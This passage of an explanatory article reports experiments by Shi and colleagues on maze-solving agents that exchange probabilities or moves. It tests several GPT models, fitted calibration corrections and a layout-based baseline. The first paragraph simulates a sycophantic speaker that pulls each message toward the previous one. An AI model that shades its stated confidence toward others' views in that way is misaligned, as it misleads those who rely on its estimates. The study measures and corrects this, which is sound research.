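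Shi and colleagues began with small neural networks trained on mazes. Success rose steadily over the four rounds when the networks exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. The researchers then distorted the probabilities by changing the confidence they expressed and pulling each message toward the one before it, as a sycophantic speaker might. Success collapsed, but a correction based on both the distorted message and the previous one restored nearly all of it.

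The listener needs the previous message to make the correction, because the same stated number can come from different real estimates. Suppose a speaker adds to each estimate half of the previous message's distance from 1/2. The speaker then says 0.75 both when the previous message was 0.8 and the real estimate is 0.6, and when the previous message was 0.5 and the real estimate is 0.75.

The next test used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. Stating probabilities instead of naming moves helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly and did not help the other three. Shi and colleagues then used conversations about 100 other mazes to fit a correction to the probabilities. The correction at least doubled every model's average success after four rounds, compared with the uncorrected probabilities, and significantly reduced errors in conversation calibration.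 Asking a model the same question ten times and sending the share of times it gave each answer worked about as well as the correction for GPT-4.1-mini, but did not help GPT-5.4-nano.

Part of the gain comes from the layout of the mazes, which run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule replaced the model's forecast with an even split between down and right whenever the model favoured up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the fitted correction. For GPT-5, the fitted correction did slightly better, which is weak evidence that it also conveyed something about the particular maze.

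Longer messages did not help. When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-nano agents passed on full written responses, they almost never succeeded, although GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it has the whole map. In HiddenBench, agents solved nearly every problem when they disclosed their evidence. This is probably because they had to state it as a few short facts, while the maze agents could fill their messages with reasoning. A maze agent could have described its 18 visible squares in a line or two of text, which might have worked better than either probabilities or long explanations.

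The maze experiment supports the idea that messages are more useful when each is calibrated given the previous one, but it does not test the bounds on how long agreement takes. Shi and colleagues measured success, not how soon the agents' forecasts came within epsilon of each other, and they used a fitted correction instead of Converse. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a different remedy, training the models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence that others state. None of the experiments described here ran Converse with a person, so they don't show whether a doctor's replies would be calibrated enough for the theorem to apply.
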